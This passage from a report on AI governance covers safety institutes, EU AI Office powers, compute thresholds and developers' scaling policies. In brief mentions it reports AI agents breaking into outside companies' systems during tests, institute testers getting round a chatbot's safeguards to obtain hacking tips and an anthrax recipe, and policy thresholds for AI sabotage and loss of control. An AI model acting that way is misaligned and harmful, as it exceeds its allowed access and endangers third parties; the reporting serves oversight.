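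Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, went further in September 2026 by introducing a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains that the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence by what a system could do to the British authorities. The Commons scheduled a second reading for 13 November, but bills without government support rarely pass, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* rated this one's chances as poor. Still, its introduction shows that MPs know they could take the decision themselves.

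### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the earlier supervision had, in his experience, been very cooperative, and he took the requests to mean that the grace period was over. Providers of models with systemic risk, the class the AI Act supervises most closely, had to answer extra questions.

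In October the Commission opened an inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents from both companies broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered, in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If a company disagrees, judges will probably have to decide what the Act covers.

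This is much closer to what Flinders and Buller meant by depoliticization. Elected legislators wrote a broad mandate, and appointed officials decide case by case whether a developer has done enough about a model's risks. But before the Act, developers decided for themselves whether a model was fit for the European market, subject to general laws such as data protection, so the officials did not take the decision over from politicians.

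The AI Office also answers to politicians. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology and a former Finnish minister, announced the October inquiry herself. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, though it has never done so.

Legislators can also revise the mandate. In July 2026, less than two years after the AI Act became law, they amended it through the Digital Omnibus. According to the Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and added new prohibitions. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

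### What the renamings show about control

Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, renamed the British institute the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

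Kyle also insisted that the institute's work wouldn't change. Both statements can be true only if the institute was already doing little about bias. A month later, Reich described the change as only one of branding. Even so, the minister had publicly ruled out a line of research, and he didn't need a vote in Parliament to do it, whereas changing the Bank of England's statutory aims would require one.

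The American institute has had three names in three years. The Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. The center renegotiated its agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's directives, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 release from NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations.

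By October 2026 the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and the agency's general web page on AI now uses it as a title. Congress did not have to approve either renaming because it had never given the institute a name or purpose in law.

Ministers announced the changes in speeches and press releases rather than relying on the covert influence that Burnham suspected, and the institutes complied.

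### Washington draws the testers closer

The Trump administration has since brought the American center closer to the president. In April 2026 it hired a director who lost the job within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Lutnick had already invited two of the president's advisers to help run the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, when the center still had no permanent head, the Associated Press quoted former officials as saying that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

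The center has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring it more money and prominence. Others fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 had already given the most consequential new judgement to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that the director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" and that the order rules out compulsory licensing. Developers may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* makes clear that the standards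 agency has only a right to be consulted on the scheme.

The NSA's role fits institutional depoliticization better than the center's does, because a president has given an appointed official a defined decision. The standard is classified. Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same director sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments. The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

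On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other senior appointees, from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Trump's post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The Force has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities, and its charter calls for better responses to AI incidents under existing legal authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It therefore gives the government no new power over developers.

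Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that such appointments frame model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. His complaint does not fit the usual account of depoliticization well, because politicians have become more involved in the decisions while the public can no longer see them.

### What an adviser can still change

An institute without powers can still affect which dangers politicians hear about. The British institute published its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, six days after the company announced it, and security experts cited them widely. Its specialists will tell a minister who asks how well a new model can hack, but they are much less likely to say whether the model treats job applicants unfairly, because Kyle took bias out of the institute's focus. Other public bodies can study discrimination,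 but few have early access to the models.

The White House and the developers settled much of the American institute's agenda before it existed. Reich explains that they agreed in 2023 on voluntary access, chiefly to test for dangers to national security. He thinks this narrow focus helped, because a new administration would worry about biological weapons as much as the old one did. The institute outlasted the change of president in 2025. If Reich is right, to survive it had to leave out the subjects on which the parties disagreed most.

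Institutes also influence one another. In November 2024 the American institute helped to launch an international network of them in San Francisco, with ten founding members that included Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU. The network is meant to develop and spread testing methods, and it cannot bind anyone. Reich describes its founders' choice between basing it on democracy and human rights, which would leave China out, and basing it on open science, which would admit any government that wanted to join. This is a foreign policy choice, though it could easily be mistaken for a detail of scientific cooperation.

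### Critics and defenders

Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, warned that politics in the name of safety "risks building a techno-bureaucracy". He feared that people who object to surveillance or the treatment of workers would end up debating audits and reporting rules, while the business model that causes the harm went unchallenged. His precedent is political scientist Naomi Murakawa's study of President Truman's promise to protect Black Americans from mob violence. Truman's administration defined the problem as lawless violence. In Murakawa's account, this made lawful police violence look legitimate, and reformers turned to modernizing police departments.

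Chen wrote two weeks after the first institutes were announced, and he criticized the language of safety more than any organization. Read as a prediction, his article has come partly true. The British and American institutes spend their time on technical evaluation, and neither has a mandate to question how AI companies make money. In Europe, however, the AI Office has since 2 December 2026 shared the enforcement of a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) explains that individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court. A technical office is thus helping to enforce a ban on the kind of present harm that Chen expected talk of safety to crowd out.

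The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic set or helped write many of the safety institutes' validation standards, so that governments came to regulate in step with the industry. Its evidence for Anthropic is weak because it cites an agreement on research and testing, which does not by itself show who chose the standard.

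The evidence on Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, is stronger. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that in October 2026 the company released a 600-question chemistry test it had built with CAISSI. Scale's head of policy called the test another tool for the government to assess AI risk. Outsiders also know little about a consortium of about 280 organizations that advises the standards agency on measuring AI. The agency has published no records of the consortium's meetings or results, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

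Defenders of the institutes reply that a government with no technical staff has to take the companies' word. Sunak told the New York Times that companies cannot be left to "mark their own homework". The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which supports his point. Its staff needed about six hours to get around the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips, and a ministry without specialists could hardly have discovered that. This argument justifies public testers but not letting companies write the tests. A larger budget would make an institute less dependent on the companies' help.

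### Results of the five-question test

The two choices that matter most here are whether a developer may release a model or keep it on the market, and which dangers outsiders look for.

| Body | Choice | Who made it before | Who makes it now | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British institute | Whether to release a model | The developer | The developer | Unchanged |
| British institute | Which dangers outsiders test for | Mostly the developer | The institute, within limits that ministers set | Moved somewhere more open |
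| American institute | Whether to release a model | The developer | The developer | Unchanged |
| American institute | Which dangers outsiders test for | Mostly the developer | The center, under growing White House direction | Moved somewhere more open at first; largely reversed in 2026 |
| EU AI Office | Whether a general-purpose model may stay on the market | The developer | The developer, subject to the Commission's veto | Moved somewhere more open |

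In Britain, a minister can reopen the choice of which dangers the institute tests for by giving a speech, and MPs can question the minister about that choice. The institute publishes research but reports the flaws it finds to the developer, and the New York Times agreed not to name the system that gave its testers the anthrax recipe. There may be good reasons for that secrecy, but the people who use the system can't assess them. The public has no formal right to object to what the institute tests or leaves out.

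In the United States, a president can redirect the testers even more easily, and Congress could still give them a fixed purpose by law. But members of Congress can hardly dispute unpublished findings, and the NSA's classified standard is even harder to contest. Designation under that standard is less open than the center's earlier public testing, though its effects are limited while developers can decline to take part.

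The result is clearest in the EU, where the Commission must give reasons for a fine and a developer can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice. The AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers, so people who had no say in a developer's decision can at least object to it. But a complaint doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and a team of 36 has limited capacity to investigate.

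National voters may see the EU arrangement differently. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, and national authorities still have such powers over personal data. But only the European Commission can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Italians who want stricter enforcement of those rules have to persuade the Commission, and their government nominates only one of its 27 members.

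## What does a compute threshold decide, and who can change it?

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs for advanced models at 10^26. By setting a threshold, legislators decide which developers face outside scrutiny. Elected politicians can still change all four thresholds, or stop officials from changing them. But the effect of a threshold also changes when nobody amends it, because developers need less computation each year to build an equally capable model.

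### Counting the arithmetic

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer's computers process text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token they make a forward pass, which produces a prediction, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the total training compute C is therefore roughly

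C ≈ 6ND

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same formula, with P in place of N, for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so for them N should include only that fraction.

Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives

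C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly twice the EU threshold but less than a fifth of the American one. The developer would have to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks under EU law, but would have no obligations for it under the three state laws.

Suppose that better training methods let a rival match this model a year later with a third of the compute. That rate is realistic, since Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. The rival's model would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the EU threshold, although it could do everything the first model can, including cause the same harm.

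Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts either method and tolerates an error of 30 per cent. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10^25 and still be within that margin.

Deciding what compute to count is partly a policy choice. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic text and trains on the best ten, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 included. It leaves out experiments that only informed the researchers, and the training of a larger "parent" model used to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A developer with a very large parent model may therefore be able to produce a small, capable model whose count stays below the threshold.

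Under a separate test, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025).

### Four laws and a revoked order

| Measure | Compute line | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the line |
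|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects; or all three by amending the Act |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million | In force | The state legislature, on yearly official advice |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The state legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | $500 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | The state legislature |
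| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26 | None | Revoked January 2025 | The president, or the Commerce Secretary under the order |

The EU's compute threshold only creates a presumption. A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the criteria include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the number of registered users.

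The thresholds in American state laws are firmer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois tests as similar to those in California and New York. In all three states, a developer whose model passes 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", and one with annual gross revenue above $500 million is also a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028.

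Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that these laws apply to any developer whose models people can use in the states that passed them, which in practice means every major developer in the world.

Europe has a second threshold at 10^23 FLOP. A model above it that can generate language, or turn text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose and so falls under the Act's basic rules on documentation and copyright. The Commission set this number in its guidelines, not in the Act, and raised it after a one-month public consultation. Some of the smaller models it had first used as reference points came from universities and non-profits, and it decided they were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. By changing its list of examples, the Commission settled the political question of whether academic researchers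 should carry the same duties as companies.

### The choices inside the number

In 2023 the EU's negotiators and the White House considered much the same AI models, but the White House settled on a compute threshold ten times higher. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which put it above the European threshold and below the American one. No measurement could have shown which threshold was right, because each government was choosing how many developers to cover and how soon.

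The revenue test makes this choice clearer. California's bill originally set it at $100 million, and its sponsors raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not how dangerous its model is. A young company with billions from investors but little revenue could train one of the world's most powerful models and owe only the lighter duties.

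Legislators must also decide which harms the duties concern. California's law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage, and lawful activity by the federal government is exempt.

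In its analysis, the committee lists many other risks of advanced models, including deepfakes, bias and lost jobs. It notes that several have already had real effects, while experts still dispute the risk of losing control of AI. The bill nevertheless covers loss of control and leaves out lost jobs. There are reasonable grounds for this, since other laws deal with discrimination and a catastrophe is hard to repair. But it is still a choice, and the 10^26 threshold does not show which harms the law covers. The EU tied its threshold to a much wider set of harms, including those to public health, fundamental rights and "society as a whole".

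SB 53 only encourages developers to report serious incidents involving models trained with less than 10^26 operations. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because it left out smaller, specialized models that might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered, or more so. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. The new law required much less of developers, which probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

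In the first typology, a compute threshold is rule-based depoliticization. Gordon Brown's golden rule limited his own freedom, but a compute threshold mostly limits developers. It also restricts officials, since a regulator in Illinois cannot apply the statute to a worrying model that falls below 10^26 operations. Officials in Brussels have kept more discretion because the Commission can designate such a model.

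### How each line can move

Under Article 51, the Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole law. *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission first consults experts from every member state, then adopts the act and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Either can stop the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to amend the threshold at any time. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

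A new EU compute threshold could take effect within months and without a vote. Parliament and the Council can block a change, but they can't use this procedure to force one. If the Commission does nothing, they have to amend the Act to change the threshold, and only the Commission can formally propose that.

The European Commission has so far not changed the threshold. Its *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" that should be adjusted over time. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the number among the year's priorities and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and several governments had urged an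 update but that the Commission had not committed to one. When legislators amended the Act that July, they revised the procedure for delegated acts to cover some new powers but did not change Article 51.

California considered a similar arrangement and dropped it. SB 1047 would have created a board that could update which models the law covered, and an early version of SB 53 gave such a power to the Attorney General. The final version of SB 53 removed that power, again to meet opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must consult academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies, and advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department may recommend replacing compute with a measure of what models can do, but only legislators can act on the advice.

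This keeps the decision with elected politicians, who vote on it in public, but it is slower. A company that opposes a lower threshold only has to block a bill, which is usually easier than passing one. The opponents who asked for the change may have had this in mind.

The federal threshold was the easiest to change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and let the Commerce Secretary replace that number with better technical conditions. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and he didn't need a vote, a consultation or a stated reason to do so. The order had shifted a little of the developers' freedom to the White House, and the revocation gave it back. Anyone who wanted the threshold restored had to persuade Trump or Congress, so a decision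 that a president can easily reverse may still be very hard for everyone else to change.

### What the EU may not delegate

European law has a test for separating political choices from technical ones. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets legislators delegate only the "non-essential elements" of a law to the Commission, so they have to settle the essential ones themselves. The treaty doesn't define "essential", so the Court of Justice has worked out its meaning case by case.

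In a leading case, *European Parliament v Council* (2012), the Council had used a procedure meant for technical additions to adopt rules on how border guards patrolling at sea could stop, search and divert ships. The Court annulled the rules. It held that granting such powers requires weighing conflicting interests, and that the powers could interfere so seriously with the rights of people on board that the legislature had to decide on them. An older line of cases, beginning with *Meroni* in 1958, similarly allows clearly defined powers, but not wide discretion, to be transferred to other bodies.

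Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, uses this doctrine to criticize the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Both laws require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks to public goods such as public security, public health and civic discourse, but neither clearly defines these goods. The companies, supervised by the Commission, have to decide what civic discourse is and how far to restrict free expression to protect it. Palumbo regards these as the kind of controversial choices that the Court reserves for legislators, and he fears arbitrary decisions and unclear responsibility.

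He criticizes how risk is managed after a law has classified a company's product, and does not argue against the compute threshold itself. The threshold would probably pass the Court's test, because legislators chose the first number, set the grounds on which the Commission may change it, and kept a veto. If the Commission raised the threshold to keep pace with the most advanced models, it would be filling in a detail. If it raised the threshold so far that no model qualified, it would in effect repeal the duties, and a court could well find that it had changed something essential.

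Even a method of measurement can cross that boundary. Palumbo cites Dyson's lawsuit over energy labels for vacuum cleaners. Legislators had asked for labels showing energy consumption during use, but the Commission had cleaners tested with empty dust containers, which Dyson said favoured its competitors' bagged machines. The EU's General Court annulled the labelling rules in 2018 because the Commission had disregarded an essential element of the parent law by choosing that test. Rules on what counts as training compute could raise a similar problem if the Commission wrote them into a delegated act. Its guidelines don't bind providers, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

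Palumbo's broader charge is harder to accept in full. Laws on product safety and the workplace have long required companies to judge what is safe enough, supervised by a regulator and the courts. Developers also used to make all these judgements without any supervision, so the AI Act has taken less from the legislature than his account implies. But he does identify where the discretion is. The Act specifies how much computation brings a model under closer oversight but is vague about what that oversight should achieve, so a dispute over the threshold can easily distract from the more important argument about the aims of oversight.

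### Does compute track risk?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models often outperform much larger ones from a year or two earlier. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, the year after its release. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B took about a fifth as much compute to train.

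Better data, distillation and access to tools all improve a model without adding much to its measured compute. She adds that researchers can predict fairly well how extra compute will reduce a model's average error, but not which abilities will appear, which is what a regulator needs to know. She recommends thresholds that adjust over time and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

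Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study AI governance, accept many of these limitations in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) but still defend the thresholds. More compute tends to produce more capable models, which can do more harm. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and outsiders can check the estimate against chips and electricity. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, and to base precautions on what they learn from that closer look.

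Events since then have strengthened Hooker's argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active at a time, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In January 2025 it released R1, which was built on V3 and rivalled OpenAI's best public system on many reasoning tests. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported a month later that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, were undermining the compute threshold. Later that year Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its weaker predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it expected compute to rise again with the next generation.

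Developers can also increase inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering. A model that works on a hard problem for an hour may solve what it could not solve in a few seconds, but the training count does not include that computation. The same model can therefore become more dangerous after release because somebody pays for more inference compute.

More and more models exceed the thresholds. Epoch AI had identified over 30 above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens more would follow within months. For 10^26, Crowell & Moring reported only a handful in 2026 and cited projections by unnamed analysts of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. This growth is consistent with the DeepSeek example because chips become cheaper and budgets grow at the same time as methods improve. A fixed threshold therefore covers many models that are no longer unusual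 and misses some that match the best of a year or two ago.

Britain's monetary targets of the 1980s failed in a similar way because money supply growth proved a poor guide to inflation. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once governments use it for control. Developers have an incentive to stay just under a compute threshold, but most of the drift so far probably comes from ordinary attempts to save money.

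These problems weaken the case for compute as a measure of risk more than the case for Heim and Koessler's use of it as a first filter. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and its procedures allow for mistakes in both directions. The Commission can designate a dangerous model that used little compute, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced. The state laws have no equivalent procedures, so the threshold is the final filter as well as the first. That is tolerable while the duties are fairly light, but it would be a serious fault if a state used the same threshold to decide which models a company may release.

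Some researchers propose a threshold that adjusts automatically. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If the law instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, it would apply to a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The threshold would then stay current even if legislators neglected it. But nobody would have to defend the number again, and a company could release increasingly capable models without new duties as long as its rivals had used over ten times as much compute. An expiry date would force legislators to review the number without fixing the outcome in advance.

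### Who can object

In the EU and the three states, legislators now decide in a published law how much outside scrutiny a model receives, which moves that choice to a more open forum. The federal order moved it to the president for 15 months, and then it went back to the developers.

Legislators have been much clearer about the numbers than about the judgements behind them. Recital 111 explains that the threshold should change as technology does, but readers of the Act cannot tell how much risk legislators thought a model at 10^25 FLOP would pose, or how much they would accept. The judgement behind the $500 million test is easier to see, since the test plainly spares smaller companies.

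Developers have by far the strongest standing to object. A European provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, often before training begins, and can submit evidence that the model isn't among the most advanced. The burden of proof is on the provider, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. But the Commission must show the provider a draft of any rejection, hear its reply, let it see the file and give reasons. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

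People who think a model below the threshold is dangerous have no matching right. The AI Act's scientific panel can send the Commission a formal alert, but neither an alert nor a complaint to the AI Office obliges the Commission to designate the model. In the American states, such people can only ask legislators to change the law. They may also struggle to find out whether a model is below the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the compute estimates behind the list can stay confidential as trade secrets. Outsiders therefore rely on groups such as Epoch AI to estimate compute from what developers disclose.

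## Who sets acceptable risk when AI developers write their own scaling policies?

The developers decide how much risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one senior employee normally have the final say on a model, and at OpenAI, the company's leaders do. New rules in California and the EU require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither sets a probability of catastrophe above which a developer must hold a model back.

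### How a scaling policy works

A scaling policy consists of if-then commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, shows this structure most clearly. It had five steps for weapons.

1. Anthropic chose a harm to guard against, in this case an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It set a capability threshold. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Testers compared this help with what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023.
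3. Staff tested each model that was notably more capable than the last one they had fully assessed. If they couldn't show that it was far enough below the threshold, Anthropic treated it as having crossed.
4. Crossing the threshold triggered a package of safeguards called ASL-3, for the third AI Safety Level. The package guarded against misuse by customers and against theft of the model's weights by attackers other than states.
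5. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether the safeguards met the standard. If they did not, Anthropic had to restrict the model and further training.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model.

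Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, in force since 8 July 2026, still has thresholds but is less definite about what a developer should do when a model reaches one. Anthropic found it too rigid to list the controls that future models would need. It now recommends that a developer "make a strong argument" that its model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

### Four value judgements

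| Judgement | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harms count | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |
| How much risk is acceptable | As much as a "strong argument" can defend | What remains once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | What a safety case shows to be acceptable |
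| Who signs off | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on an internal group's advice | Internal governance bodies |
| What a rival's conduct may excuse | Going ahead when the industry's overall risk is high | Weaker safeguards | Not adopting the measures |

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. California's law sets the threshold at more than 50 people or $1 billion. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi found this reasoning entirely unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, noting that the old framework had set its top level at a model able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list five months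 after OpenAI dropped persuasion. Both companies had access to the same research, so they probably disagreed about which harms they were responsible for.

The policies are vaguest on the second judgement. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Even whether a model has crossed a threshold can be a matter of opinion. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had crossed one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

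Employees of the company that wants to sell the model decide whether its risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, The Decoder reported, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations but management makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board.

A developer's standard for acceptable risk can change because of what a rival does. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might now release a model it judged to pose "critical risk" if another company had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge publicly that it is adjusting its safeguards, and keep them stronger than the rival's. Anthropic allows a similar argument from marginal risk, the risk its models add to that already posed by other companies' models. If this argument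 is a major factor in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must both approve the risk report.

Any polluting corporation in Hay's example could make the same argument from marginal risk. Anthropic describes its situation as a collective action problem too, and wants outside bodies to judge every developer's safety arguments.

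### Two ways to read a company's promise

Flinders and Buller describe tactics that politicians use, and no politician wrote these policies. One could still say that governments depoliticized the question of acceptable risk by leaving it to the companies, and there is some evidence that they did so deliberately. At the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks stating the thresholds at which they would deem severe risks intolerable. The governments could have proposed thresholds of their own but asked the companies to set them.

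One could argue the opposite, that the companies politicized the question, because publishing a judgement that executives used to make in private makes it more political in Hay's terms. The dispute about persuasion was possible only because OpenAI had published one list of dangers and then a shorter one.

The second reading fits better when scaling policies are compared with what companies did before. Ministers had never set a level of acceptable risk for AI, so they had no decision to hand over, and they kept the power to legislate. But the first reading is still partly right, because once companies have published thresholds, a minister who would rather not legislate can point to them, much as Brown could point to his golden rule. The thresholds are an even more convenient excuse than Brown's rule because the minister didn't set them.

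### Do the policies tie their authors' hands?

Public commitments supposedly make it harder for a developer to give in to commercial pressure later. Anthropic (2026) claims some success with this in the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy. It says it built better filters against questions about biological weapons because its rules required them, and it switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own record, but the filters exist and other companies have copied them.

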